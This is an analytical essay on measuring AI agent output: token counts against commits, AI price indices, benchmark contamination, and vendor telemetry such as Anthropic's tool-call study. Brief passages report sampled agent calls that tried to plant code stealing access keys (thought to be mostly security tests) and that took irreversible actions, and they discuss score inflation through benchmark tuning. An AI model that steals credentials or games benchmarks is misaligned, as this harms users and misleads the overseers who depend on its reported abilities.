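The best evidence on whether tokens track output comes from the JetBrains study, published in November 2026. JetBrains makes tools for programmers, and its internal gateway logs every call that its engineers' coding agents make. The researchers matched these logs with the engineers' commits (the sets of code changes they submitted) for 404 people over five weeks in June, July and August 2026. Earlier research had mostly compared different engineers or companies, where heavy token users may also have different jobs. This study could compare each engineer's busy and quiet weeks.

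It did so with a fixed-effects model:

E[tokens for engineer *i* in week *t*] = exp(*c*ᵢ + *d* × log(commits) + *w*ₜ)

The term *c*ᵢ is the engineer's usual level of use, so it absorbs anything lasting about the person, such as role or habits. The term *w*ₜ absorbs whatever affected everybody that week, such as the release of a new model. With these accounted for, *d* measures how closely tokens follow commits. If *d* were 1, twice the commits would go with twice the tokens. The estimate was 0.26, and 2 to the power 0.26 is about 1.2, so a week with double the commits goes with about a fifth more tokens.

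A manager who sets token budgets would want to know the reverse, how commits change when token use doubles. That slope was 0.13, so a doubling of token use went with about 10 percent more commits, with a confidence interval from 2 to 25 percent. Both slopes are low because tokens and commits are only weakly related. If they changed in proportion, each slope would be close to 1. The product of the two slopes, about 0.03, is roughly the share of the week-to-week variation in one that the other accounts for.

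The researchers also sorted the weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, the week at the 90th percentile of token use used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as the week at the 10th, depending on the group. Differences between engineers accounted for 79 percent of the variation. Combining engineers into teams didn't strengthen the link between tokens and commits, so the noise doesn't simply average out across a team.

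Commits are a crude measure of output, and the study checked in several ways whether that explains the result. A commit may fix a typing error or add a feature, and some engineers split their work into many small commits. This noise pushes *d* towards zero. Correcting for it with the number of changed lines raised *d* to 0.48, still less than half of what a proportional link would give. The study also checked whether commits lagged behind token use. The two were most closely related on the same day, and the relation disappeared after about four working days, so a week is long enough to capture most of it.

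Commits still don't measure code review, design, research or the quality of the code, which is a serious gap because agents do all these kinds of work and affect the code's quality. In a company survey, technical staff reported using a coding agent for something other than coding in 89 percent of their evaluations. About half had used it to analyse data, and 44 percent for research. By the study's best estimate, up to two fifths of the tokens didn't vary with the week's commits. Some of those tokens may have gone into work that commits don't record, and some may have been wasted. When the survey asked what had made people lose time, the most common complaint was wrong or low-quality output, which appeared in 49 percent of answers.

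The engineers chose how much to use their agents, so the 10 percent is an association. A company that forced its staff to double their token use might get more or less than that. JetBrains is also unusual because it builds AI coding tools, and some of the tokens may come from staff testing them. But the study cites similar evidence from a company that ordered its engineers to double their merged changes. They did, while spending on tokens rose at least twentyfold.

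Growth in total tokens can represent very different amounts of extra work, depending on where it comes from. If a hundred more engineers start using agents in the same way as the first hundred, tokens double and the work probably doubles too. If the first hundred double their own use, the JetBrains figure suggests about a tenth more commits. A national or company-wide token total rises by the same amount in both cases.

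### Long runs and cheap tokens

Benchmarks can measure success more strictly than commits can, because each task comes with tests that a correct solution must pass. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* ran eight models four times on each of 500 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, all with the same harness. The models are now several generations old, but the design is useful because the job stays fixed while the token count varies.

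Token use varied widely between runs on the same bug. On average, the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. When each set of four runs was ranked by cost, success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then stopped improving. The paper's introduction describes accuracy as falling at the highest cost, but its detailed results show a plateau more clearly than a fall. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

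The pattern is steeper across different bugs, because agents most often failed to fix the bugs on which they used the most tokens. Difficulty explains only part of this. Professional developers had estimated how long each bug would take a person, and these estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the tokens that agents used. Agents used more tokens on nearly 7 percent of the bugs estimated to take a developer no more than 15 minutes than on the average bug estimated to take over an hour. So a token count is a poor measure of the size of a job, even when the job is precisely defined.

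The extra tokens are sometimes useful. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* used language models to simulate employees, each of whom supervised an agent and decided after every exchange whether to accept the result or ask for more. It told some to keep the agent working and others to get a correct result with few tokens. On software bugs, the second group used 9,400 tokens per task, compared with 21,100 for the first, and their agents succeeded about as often (48.2 percent of the time, compared with 48.8). On the hard bugs, though, the second group's agents succeeded only 25.0 percent of the time, compared with 39.8 percent for the first group's.

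The paper's proposed target, successful tasks divided by computing cost, helps explain the risk. Extra spending improves this ratio only if it yields more successful tasks per dollar than the spending so far. Suppose agents repair 50 bugs for $100, and another $100 would repair 10 harder ones. The ratio would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 repairs per dollar, so a company following the target would stop after the first 50. Yet each harder repair would cost $10, and if a repair is worth $240, as in the billing example, the company should pay for them. Such a ratio is better than a token count, but it doesn't measure the value of the work.

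The price of a token has fallen fast, but a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more to use for the same job. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair of eight models on nine sets of tasks, from competition mathematics to writing code. In 55 of the 252 comparisons, or 21.8 percent, the model with the lower list price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78 percent below that of GPT-5.2, but running all the tasks on it cost $643, against $527 for GPT-5.2. An expanded version of the paper, with twelve sets of tasks, found such reversals in 32 percent of comparisons.

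Reasoning tokens cause most of the reversals. On one mathematics problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 wrote fewer than 600 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash wrote over 11,000. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the costs without reasoning tokens, 70 percent of the reversals disappeared. The number of reasoning tokens could also vary by a factor of up to 9.7 when the same model answered the same query again. A company that moves its work to a model with cheaper tokens may therefore use many more tokens and pay more for the same output.

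### The leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

Some companies nevertheless began to judge engineers by how many tokens they used. According to the JetBrains study, an employee at Meta built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to be the company's biggest user of tokens. Executives at Nvidia and Meta said a good engineer's tokens should cost a sizeable fraction of what the engineer earns. Salesforce set a monthly spending minimum.

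Token counts are very easy to inflate because the harness sends the whole history again with each new message. At the end of the billing repair, the history is 110,000 tokens long. If the engineer keeps the session open and types "are you sure?" a hundred times, this adds at least 11 million tokens, nearly three times as many as the repair itself, and takes at most a few minutes. Nobody knows how many employees did this sort of thing. Press reports describe staff inflating their use to climb the rankings, but the JetBrains study rightly calls that evidence anecdotal.

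The Meta dashboard came down after the press reported on it, and the company has since told engineers it won't use token counts to evaluate their impact. Amazon scrapped its leaderboard and then called token use a "deeply flawed" measure of how teams use AI. These decisions remove the reason to cheat, but they don't make the count a good measure. The 39- to 240-fold spread at JetBrains appeared even though the company had set no target.

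Several companies then capped token use, an approach with a similar weakness. At JetBrains the heaviest third of users accounted for 79 percent of all tokens, so a cap would mostly affect them. But 36 percent of their tokens were unrelated to commits, compared with about half for everyone else. A cap therefore cuts productive use along with waste, and managers can't tell the two apart from the token count.

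Token thresholds also make poor tests of who has adopted AI. When the software engineer Steve Yegge called Google's adoption of AI shallow, Google replied that it had 40,000 weekly users of agents. Yegge answered with a threshold for adoption of four million tokens a day. Both could be right, since many people use agents a little and a few use them heavily. A single billing repair can use four million tokens, and a less efficient model could use that many on an easier job. The JetBrains study suggests counting the share of engineers who use agents on most working days, which doesn't depend on how long the history is.

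### What a token count is good for

Still, token counts have some advantages over better measures of output. They are available sooner. EconoTimes published the OpenRouter totals for the week of 23 to 29 November on 1 December, while the US Census Bureau's large annual survey runs about two years behind. Token counts also include work that other records leave out, such as failed runs, research that never led to a commit, and the checking of 20,000 old invoices that no clerk would have looked at. Nobody has to decide what such work is worth before counting it.

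Vendors' token counts have one large gap, because they exclude models that companies download and run on their own computers. Xinhua reports that people have downloaded Chinese open models more than ten billion times. Many downloads lead to little or no use, but vendors' counts would miss whatever use there is, and they would fall if a big customer moved its agents to its own computers.

Tokens are most reliable as a measure of the resources that agents consume. Over five weeks, the ranking of JetBrains engineers by token use was stable enough to show who would need the largest budget, even though single weeks were erratic. Forecasters can use token totals in much the same way to predict demand for computing, but they must separate cached tokens from the rest because token counts can grow much faster than computing capacity. In China, computing capacity for AI grew by 177 percent in the year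 to June 2026, according to Xinhua, while the reported number of tokens grew fivefold in the last six months of that year. Re-reading tokens from the cache, which takes little computing, may explain part of the difference, as may smaller models and better use of the machines.

A token count can also set an upper limit on how much work agents have done. If no agent has completed a certain kind of job with fewer than *m* tokens, then agents can have completed at most *T*/*m* such jobs with *T* tokens. Suppose a contractor claims that its agents made 300 billing repairs in a month, and its vendor's invoice shows 40 million tokens. If the lowest recorded token use for a repair is 500,000, the agents can have made at most 80, and the contractor would need to explain the discrepancy. Such invoices would also help a regulator who suspects a company of under-reporting. If the company reports almost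 no agent activity but pays for billions of tokens a month, it is certainly running AI models, though it may be wasting the tokens.

The ceiling can't serve as an estimate, because the true number could be anywhere from zero to 80. It also has to be updated regularly, because any improvement in a harness or a model can lower *m*. An auditor who used last year's minimum could accuse an honest contractor of fraud.

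## Quality adjustment and price indices for AI services

A token bought in 2026 is a different product from a token bought in 2024, although vendors meter both in the same way. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, according to Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). Tokens also differ in quality at any one time. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that token prices span two orders of magnitude, and that the differences correspond to a model's benchmark scores, depth of reasoning and reliability.

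Adding these tokens together gives a total with no fixed meaning. Statisticians can instead divide total spending on them by a deflator, as they do for law firms and hospitals, but they still have to decide what counts as the same quality.

### Three ways to follow a price

A matched-model index avoids judging quality at all. It compares each product's price with the price of the same product a month earlier and averages the changes. For the *n* models on sale in both months, the index *I* changes by

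log *I*ₜ − log *I*ₜ₋₁ = (1/*n*) × Σ (log *p*ᵢₜ − log *p*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

where *p*ᵢₜ is the price of model *i* in month *t*. A new model enters the calculation only in its second month, so the index ignores any improvement it offered over older models at launch.

A hedonic index estimates how prices depend on quality and removes that part of the change. The usual form is the time-dummy regression:

log *p*ᵢₜ = *α* + *βθ*ᵢ + *δ*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

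Here *θ*ᵢ is the quality of product *i*, *β* is how steeply price rises with quality, and *ε*ᵢₜ is the error. The month effect *δ*ₜ measures the price level at constant quality. If *δ*ₜ falls by 0.1 from one month to the next, a product of any given quality has become about 10 percent cheaper.

A threshold index tracks the price of the cheapest product that meets a fixed level of quality. The three methods can give different results even in a market with three models.

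| Model | Capability | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $2 | $2 |
| B | 2 | $4 | $4 |
| C | 3 | not on sale | $3 |

The matched-model index doesn't change, because A and B cost the same in both years. In the regression, each extra point of capability is associated with a price about 35 percent higher. The average price on sale rose by 2 percent, but average capability rose by half a point, which corresponds to a 16 percent higher price. Dividing 1.02 by 1.16 gives 0.88, so the hedonic index falls by 12 percent. The cheapest model with a capability of at least 2 cost $4 in year 1 and $3 in year 2, so a threshold index set at that level falls by 25 percent. If spending on these models doubled, the estimated volume would grow by a factor of 2 with the matched-model index, 2.3 with the hedonic index and 2.7 with the threshold index.

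The matched-model index would have captured some of the change if the sellers of A and B had cut their prices when C arrived. It works well where competition forces such cuts, but fails where sellers keep their old list prices and customers move to the new product.

### The older quarrel over quality

Andrew Court, an economist for the American car industry, introduced the word "hedonic" for such indices in 1939. Griliches revived the method in a 1961 study of car prices for a committee reviewing the federal price statistics. He regressed the list prices of American cars on their horsepower, weight and length, and on features such as automatic transmission. He found that much of the apparent rise in car prices reflected larger and more powerful cars.

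Computers made the issue more pressing. American national accountants had long assumed that computer prices didn't change, so a faster machine at the same price counted as the same amount of output. In 1985 the Bureau of Economic Analysis adopted a hedonic index that it had developed with IBM, and measured investment in computers began to grow much faster. Edward Denison, a pioneer of growth accounting, objected that capital goods should be measured by what they cost to produce, so an improvement that adds no cost should not count as more capital.

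The dispute became political when the US Senate Finance Committee appointed a commission under the economist Michael Boskin to examine the consumer price index. The commission, which included Griliches, reported in December 1996 that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year. It attributed 0.6 points of this to new products and better quality. Pensions and income tax brackets rise with the index, so a lower figure would have reduced pensions and raised taxes.

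Critics thought the quality component was too large or too subjective. The commission had no studies for many products and relied on its members' judgement. For fresh fruit and vegetables, it asked how much a shopper would pay to have the modern selection instead of the one available thirty years before, and settled on 20 percent. Dean Baker, an economist who opposed cutting the index, argued that an error as large as the commission estimated, projected back, would imply that American families of the 1950s were implausibly poor. Brent Moulton and Karin Moses of the Bureau of Labor Statistics showed in 1997 that the Bureau's existing methods already removed a good deal of quality change. In 2002 a National Research Council panel advised the Bureau to be more cautious in extending hedonic methods.

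The economics blog Conversable Economist argues that hedonic adjustment tracks the quality of what sellers supply, but buyers may not value all of it. The official price of a computer with fixed characteristics fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018, but few people in 2018 wanted a 2005 computer. Extra speed and power may also be worth little to a buyer who already has enough. Likewise, a model that can pass a harder physics exam is no better for the company whose software double-bills customers unless it also fixes more bugs.

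Published estimates of the annual fall in AI prices range from 7 percent to over 90 percent, whereas the Boskin dispute over bias in the US consumer price index concerned a fraction of a percentage point a year.

### Building an index from test scores

The most careful attempt to compare the matched-model and hedonic methods for AI is Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026). Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived pricing pages. Each price is a weighted average of the input and output prices, with three parts input to one part output, and all are for text and code models that customers call from their own software.

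Griliches could look up a car's horsepower, but a model's capability has to be inferred from its test scores. Because no single benchmark covers every model, Zhu combined 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks using a method from educational testing, which fits

log(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = *a*(*θ* − *d*) + error

to the share *s* of questions that a model answers correctly. The benchmark's difficulty is *d*, and *a* is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The logarithm stretches the ends of the scale, so an improvement from 98 to 99 percent counts about 18 times as much as one from 50 to 51. Ten "anchor" benchmarks, which have scores for both older and newer models, tie the generations together. Zhu estimated their difficulty first and then fitted all the others to them.

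Zhu then ran the time-dummy regression on overlapping 13-month windows and linked the latest monthly change from each. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or 7 percent. The hedonic index fell by 0.51, or about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. The average posted price rose by 0.07 a year in logs, but the average capability of the models on sale also rose. Subtracting the estimated value of that gain, 0.58 a year, gives the fall of 0.51. As in the three-model example, the whole decline comes from better models entering at similar prices.

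Computer chips had shown the same pattern. Zhu cites research by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, who found that the official matched-model index understated the fall in chip prices once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of existing chips. The Bureau of Labor Statistics still uses matched models, without hedonic adjustment, to price software in the consumer price index.

AI prices fell in a few steps, with half of the decline coming in February and September 2025. Two cheap models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, account for most of the September step. From January to July 2026 the hedonic index didn't fall. The annual rate of 0.51 therefore averages a year of steep decline and a flat half-year, and it would be a poor forecast for 2027.

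The result also depends on how the regression handles errors in the capability scale. If it treats every capability estimate as exact, the rate is 0.89 a year. A standard correction for measurement error gives 0.75. The 0.51 comes from the method Zhu registered in advance, which draws twenty plausible values for each model's capability and tends to understate the link between capability and price. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is right for these data.

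### Six suspect benchmarks

A model that has seen a test's questions in training can score well without being more capable, a problem called contamination. To look for it, Zhu checked whether models of equal overall capability but different release years scored differently on a benchmark. Nine of the ten anchor benchmarks had enough data to check, and scores differed by release year on six: MMLU, WinoGrande, AI2 ARC, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag and GSM8K. This is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it, because models released in different years also differ in other ways.

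Removing the six hardly changed the ranking of models (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.998). But the annual fall in price shrank from 0.89 to 0.38 when the regression treated capability as exact, and from 0.51 to 0.34 with the registered method. The interval for the 0.34 figure includes zero.

This happens because a price index uses the distances between models as well as their order. Suppose three models rank in the same order on two tests, but the leader is ten points ahead on one and two points ahead on the other. The tests give the same ranking but different estimates of how much better the leader is. In Zhu's case, removing the six benchmarks roughly halved the price difference associated with each unit of capability, so the same improvement in the models was worth about half as much. Agreement between leaderboards is therefore not evidence that a quality-adjusted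 price is right.

### The price of a finished task

Customers want work done, and the number of tokens a task takes can change as much as the price of a token. Zhu therefore also multiplied each model's price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests, and found no clear evidence that the quality-adjusted price per completed task fell. One version of the index rose by 0.31 a year in logs, another rose by 0.79 and a third fell by 0.48, but the interval around each estimate includes zero.

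Poor data are the main reason. The analysis firm Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to earlier months as well, so the series can't show changes in a model's token use over its life. The result doesn't establish whether tasks became cheaper, and Zhu recommends measuring tokens per task every month to find out.

The first version of the paper reported a fall in price per task, a finding Zhu later withdrew. It also put the fall in price per token at 0.73 a year, because it included August 2026, the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of the archive. The hedonic index dropped sharply that month because the source changed. The median price change among models on sale in both July and August was zero. Zhu found the problem by comparing the same models' prices across the two months, so the matched-model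 method is useful as a check even where it fails as an index.

### Dividing the price by the score

A simpler approach is to divide a model's price by its benchmark score. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, did this for 21 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026. They measured quality with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The price per token fell by 24.5 percent a year, and the capability-adjusted price fell by 38.5 percent a year. They prefer this approach to a hedonic index because hedonic methods need a stable list of features that improve gradually, whereas AI has often advanced in jumps, through new designs and larger scale.

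Zhu's rate of about 40 percent a year is close to that of Bontadini and colleagues, but the agreement is partly luck. They left out DeepSeek R1, a very cheap Chinese model released in January 2025, because they saw its price as a one-off shock from a new competitor. Zhu kept it, and it accounts for about a third of the February 2025 step. With only 21 releases, such choices affect the result a lot.

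Dividing by a capability score also requires a scale with a true zero, as weight has, and a capability index has none. On the Epoch scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so this method treats a GPT-5 token as 15 percent better. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, the ranking and the gaps would be the same, but the GPT-5 token would be treated as 67 percent better. The time-dummy regression avoids this problem because moving the zero point changes only *α*.

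Agents may eventually be easier to price than tokens. Bontadini and colleagues point out that some vendors charge for them by the conversation or task, as Salesforce does with Agentforce. A statistician could then track the price of a task directly, but would still have to adjust for the share of tasks the agent completes without help.

### The cheapest model at each level

Indices that track the cheapest model at a given level of performance show much larger price falls. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) use one in *Measuring the AI Economy* to estimate how much AI the United States produces. They start with the electricity that data centres use, calculate how many hours of each type of chip it could power, and value those hours at rental prices. By this estimate, spending on AI computing rose 2.42-fold, from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. Physical computing capacity rose more, 3.14-fold,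 because newer chips do more per dollar.

Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of this computing goes to inference, which is running models for users, and half to developing new models. To deflate the inference half, they use data from OpenRouter. Researchers had sorted the models into tiers of intelligence and recorded the lowest price of an input token in each tier every week. Korinek and McKelvey combine the monthly price changes across tiers and find that prices fell 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens of the same tier after a year.

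However, models had begun to write longer answers, so each answer used more tokens. The length of responses to benchmark questions grew about 2.2-fold a year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives 16, so a dollar bought about 16 times as much output after adjusting for length, and the deflator fell by 94 percent a year. Multiplying 16 by the 2.42-fold rise in spending gives their estimate that the volume of inference was about 39 times as large in 2025 as in 2024 (the exact growth rate is 3,754 percent).

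For the development half, they combine the growth in computing with an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a given model by about two thirds a year, which gives nearly 9-fold growth. Their production index for the whole sector, the plain average of the two halves, rose by 2,271 percent, or almost 24-fold. The same index underlies a separate account they call "AI GDP". The Fisher formula, which the official US accounts use because it treats both years' prices alike, would give about 18-fold growth on the same figures.

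Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that test performance may not translate into economic value, partly because people use powerful models for simple jobs. Their method also assumes that vendors' profit margins stayed about the same. For measuring agent work, the least convincing step is the correction for longer answers, because it comes from benchmark questions, whereas the number of tokens an agent uses depends mostly on how many steps it takes and how often it re-reads its history.

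Epoch AI measures the cost of an answer directly instead of combining separate estimates of price and length. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculate the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In their summary of the report, Roodman and Bye add that it fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but 7- to 10-fold in games.

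The cost of a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to under 5-fold a year two years later. This may be because a company can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Costs can also stall and then drop. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), costs on the advanced mathematics benchmark FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then fell sharply in mid-2026.

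Other threshold estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI's earlier estimates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen.

### One year's spending, seven volumes

Dividing the 2.42-fold rise in US compute spending by each of these price changes shows how much depends on the deflator.

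| Deflator | Price change per year | Volume growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | −7 percent | 2.6 times |
| Bontadini and colleagues, price per token | −24.5 percent | 3.2 times |
| Bontadini and colleagues, adjusted for capability | −38.5 percent | 3.9 times |
| Zhu, hedonic | −40 percent | 4.0 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | −80 to −90 percent | 12 to 24 times |
| Emberson and Roodman | −92 percent | about 31 times |
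| Korinek and McKelvey | −94 percent | 39 times |

The choice between average and cheapest prices explains part of the gap. Zhu's regression counts every listing equally, including expensive ones, while a threshold index follows only the cheapest model that meets a capability threshold. But when Zhu followed the cheapest models in the same data, their price fell by 37 percent a year among models above the January 2025 median capability and by 57 percent among those in the top quarter, both still far below 94 percent.

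The estimate of volume growth also depends on the period. Zhu's window includes the first seven months of 2026, when prices were flat. The hedonic index fell by 0.81 in logs between January and December 2025 alone, and using that decline would raise estimated volume growth from 4.0 times to about 5.4 times.

Indices also differ in whether they give more weight to the models that people use most. Zhu could test this only for 56 models with OpenRouter usage data for 2025. Weighted by usage, their quality-adjusted price fell by 3.07 a year in logs, or about 95 percent. That is slightly more than Korinek and McKelvey's estimate and would imply 52-fold growth in volume. The growth estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 13-fold to 140-fold, and customers of one marketplace may be unusually quick to switch to cheap models. Still, the result shows that a hedonic index can produce a price decline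 as steep as a threshold index does.

The correction for longer answers works in the opposite direction. Without it, Korinek and McKelvey's deflator would have implied 85-fold growth from the same spending. The other indices in the table mostly don't account for changes in tokens per task. The exceptions are those of Emberson and Roodman, who measure the cost of an answer, and possibly *The Price of Progress*, which uses the cost of running benchmarks.

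The matched-model figure of 2.6 is roughly how much output would have grown if every new model offered exactly as much quality per dollar as the old ones. This is almost certainly too low, because physical computing capacity grew 3.14-fold while algorithms were improving quickly. A 2.6-fold rise in output would mean that each unit of computing produced 17 percent less in 2025 than in 2024.

The hedonic figure of 4.0 comes from valuing better models at what vendors charge for the extra capability. Statisticians treat cars and computers in a similar way, and this figure is the most defensible of the figures for a general price index. But vendors may charge less than a model costs to run to win customers, and posted prices leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate.

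The figure of 39 shows how much more work of a fixed difficulty the money could buy if customers always moved to the cheapest model that could do it, so it is better understood as a measure of capacity than of work done. Suppose a company pays an agent $600 a year to repair 100 billing faults. If it switches to a cheaper model that can do the same job, its spending falls to about $38, and the deflator correctly shows no change in volume. If it instead keeps spending $600, but on a much more capable model that repairs the same 100 faults, the deflator shows 16 times as much output, although customers receive the same correct bills.

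### More output from better test scores

Developers already target benchmark scores because they advertise them and customers use them to compare models. A developer can tune a model to the style of a test or let test questions into its training data, perhaps by accident. The score then rises without a matching gain in useful ability. If a statistician deflates spending with a price index adjusted by that score, the quality-adjusted price appears to fall and the volume of AI output appears to grow, even though agents have done no more work.

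In Zhu's regression, a gain of one standard deviation in capability typically goes with a price 0.56 higher in logs. If tuning raised the average measured capability of the models on sale by half a standard deviation and posted prices stayed the same, the index would fall by 0.28 in logs, or 24 percent, and the same spending would appear to buy 32 percent more. Contamination that raised all scores equally in every year would have little effect on the index, which uses changes over time. Contamination is more likely to distort the index if it grows as newer models train on more of the internet, where test questions and answers circulate.

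Threshold indices are more exposed to benchmark tuning, because one model can set the price of a whole tier. Suppose the cheapest model in a tier costs $1 per million tokens, and a developer tunes a weak 20-cent model until it just qualifies. The tier's price falls by 80 percent, and measured output for the same spending rises fivefold, even if no customer buys the new model. An average over hundreds of listings would hardly move. Roodman and Bye calculate a 725-fold fall in cost by comparing o3 with GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored the same on the GPQA Diamond exam. That exam is Epoch AI's main measure, according to TechSpot, and it is also one of the six benchmarks that Zhu flagged. The 725-fold figure may therefore overstate how much cheaper equally good scientific work became.

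Matched-model indices don't use quality scores, so inflated scores can't distort them. But a vendor could replace a model with a weaker version that is cheaper to run, keeping the same name and price, and the index would show no price change.

Developers have little reason to manipulate a price index that few people use, but they have strong reasons to raise their benchmark scores, which would distort an official index even if they did not intend to influence it. They also supply much of the evidence, having reported 40 percent of the scores on Zhu's anchor benchmarks and 19 percent on the others. Bontadini and colleagues note that the Epoch Capabilities Index is a private research product, and that statistical agencies would have to agree on its methods, governance and update schedule before using it in national accounts. Independent testers with unpublished questions could make contamination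 much harder, but they would have to replace the questions regularly and link each new set to the old scale through models that had taken both tests.

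## Activity records kept by AI vendors

Spending and price indices give only an indirect estimate of how much agents do. Vendors have more direct evidence because their computers process every request an agent sends to a model. Their products also automatically record usage data, called telemetry, such as when an agent started work, which tools it used and whether the user interrupted it. Several vendors now publish statistics from these records.

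How much a vendor can see depends on how the customer uses the model. Many companies build their own agents and connect them to a model through the vendor's programming interface (API). If the company with the double-billing fault had done this, the vendor would have received 61 separate requests. It could have read each tool call and the history sent with it, but could not have reliably told that all 61 requests belonged to one job. If the engineer had used the vendor's own coding agent, the vendor could have followed the whole session, from the first instruction to the final report. Neither record would have included the maintainer's review.

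### A million tool calls

Anthropic used both sources in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy. It drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API, made by agents that thousands of customers had built. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field, such as sales, finance or customer service, made up more than a few percent.

These are shares of activity, not of jobs, because a job with more tool calls is more likely to appear in the sample. If every software job took 60 calls and every other job took 6, software could account for half of the calls but only one job in eleven.

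Privacy rules kept staff from reading the traffic, so Anthropic had its own model, Claude, label each call. Claude labeled 73 percent of calls as having human involvement, which is an upper bound, and 0.8 percent as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Humans were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical in a long job, and that complex jobs may come from experienced users, who let their agents work alone more often.

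Irreversible steps could occur in a large share of jobs even though they make up only 0.8 percent of calls, because most calls in a long job only read files or run tests. If every job took 60 calls, nearly half of all jobs could contain one irreversible step. An overseer who wants to know how many jobs could do lasting damage needs a count of jobs, which Anthropic can't get from its API records.

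The labels may also be wrong. Let *p* be the true share of irreversible calls, *s* the proportion of them that Claude catches, and *f* the proportion of other calls that it wrongly flags. The reported share is then

*r* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

If Claude missed half of the irreversible calls and raised no false alarms, the true share would be 1.6 percent. If it caught all of them but wrongly flagged one in 200 other calls, the true share would be 0.3 percent. With so many calls, random sampling error is only about 0.02 percentage points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from Claude's labels.

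Tests can also look like real work. The riskiest groups of calls included attempts to plant code that steals access keys, and Anthropic believes that many of these were security evaluations. Anthropic can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades that some agents ordered took place. It also left out any group of calls from too few customers, so a dangerous use by one or two companies would not appear in the published results.

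### From 45 seconds to 45 minutes

Anthropic measured how long each Claude Code turn lasted, counting a question from the agent or an interruption by the user as the end of a turn. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The 25-minute billing repair would have been among the longest 0.1% of turns in late September 2025.

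Whether turn length seems to have changed therefore depends on the percentile chosen. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable, while the one Anthropic highlighted almost doubled. Anthropic argues that the longest turns reveal the most ambitious uses, which is a good reason for forecasters to watch them. But these turns make up a small share of the agent's total working time. If 999 turns lasted 45 seconds each and one lasted 45 minutes, the long one would account for only about 6 percent.

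Extreme percentiles are also sensitive to who is using the product. From mid-January the 99.9th percentile of turn length fell, while the number of Claude Code users doubled by mid-February. Suppose existing users make a million turns, 1,000 of them longer than 45 minutes, and new users add another million short ones. The top thousandth then contains 2,000 turns instead of 1,000, so the cut-off falls below 45 minutes. Anthropic suggests that the end of the holidays also mattered, because users returned from hobby projects to more limited work tasks. The newsletter Latent Space notes that the figure rebounded when Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.6.

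Anthropic could separate these effects by following the same accounts from month to month, much as a matched-model index follows the same products. That would remove the effect of newcomers on the trend, but it would also leave out their work.

Even for a fixed group of users, a longer run doesn't necessarily mean more work. A better model may do the same job sooner, and Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates text 2.5 times as quickly. If generating text took up all 25 minutes of the billing repair, the fast mode would finish it in 10. Splitting the job among several copies of the agent also shortens the run. But users may give a better model harder jobs, which take longer. Runs also take longer when the agent gets stuck. When users interrupted Claude Code, the reason in 17 percent of cases was that it was slow, hanging or doing too much.

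The 99.9th percentile of agent run time rose smoothly across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users' growing trust and ambition contributed, since better models alone should have produced jumps. It also compares its figures with an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. METR's figure is the time a person would need for the task, while Anthropic's is the time the agent ran.

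Run time per turn also doesn't show how many agents are working in parallel. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10 percent of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. If three agents each work for 20 minutes at the same time, they produce an hour of agent time, but no turn lasts longer than 20 minutes.

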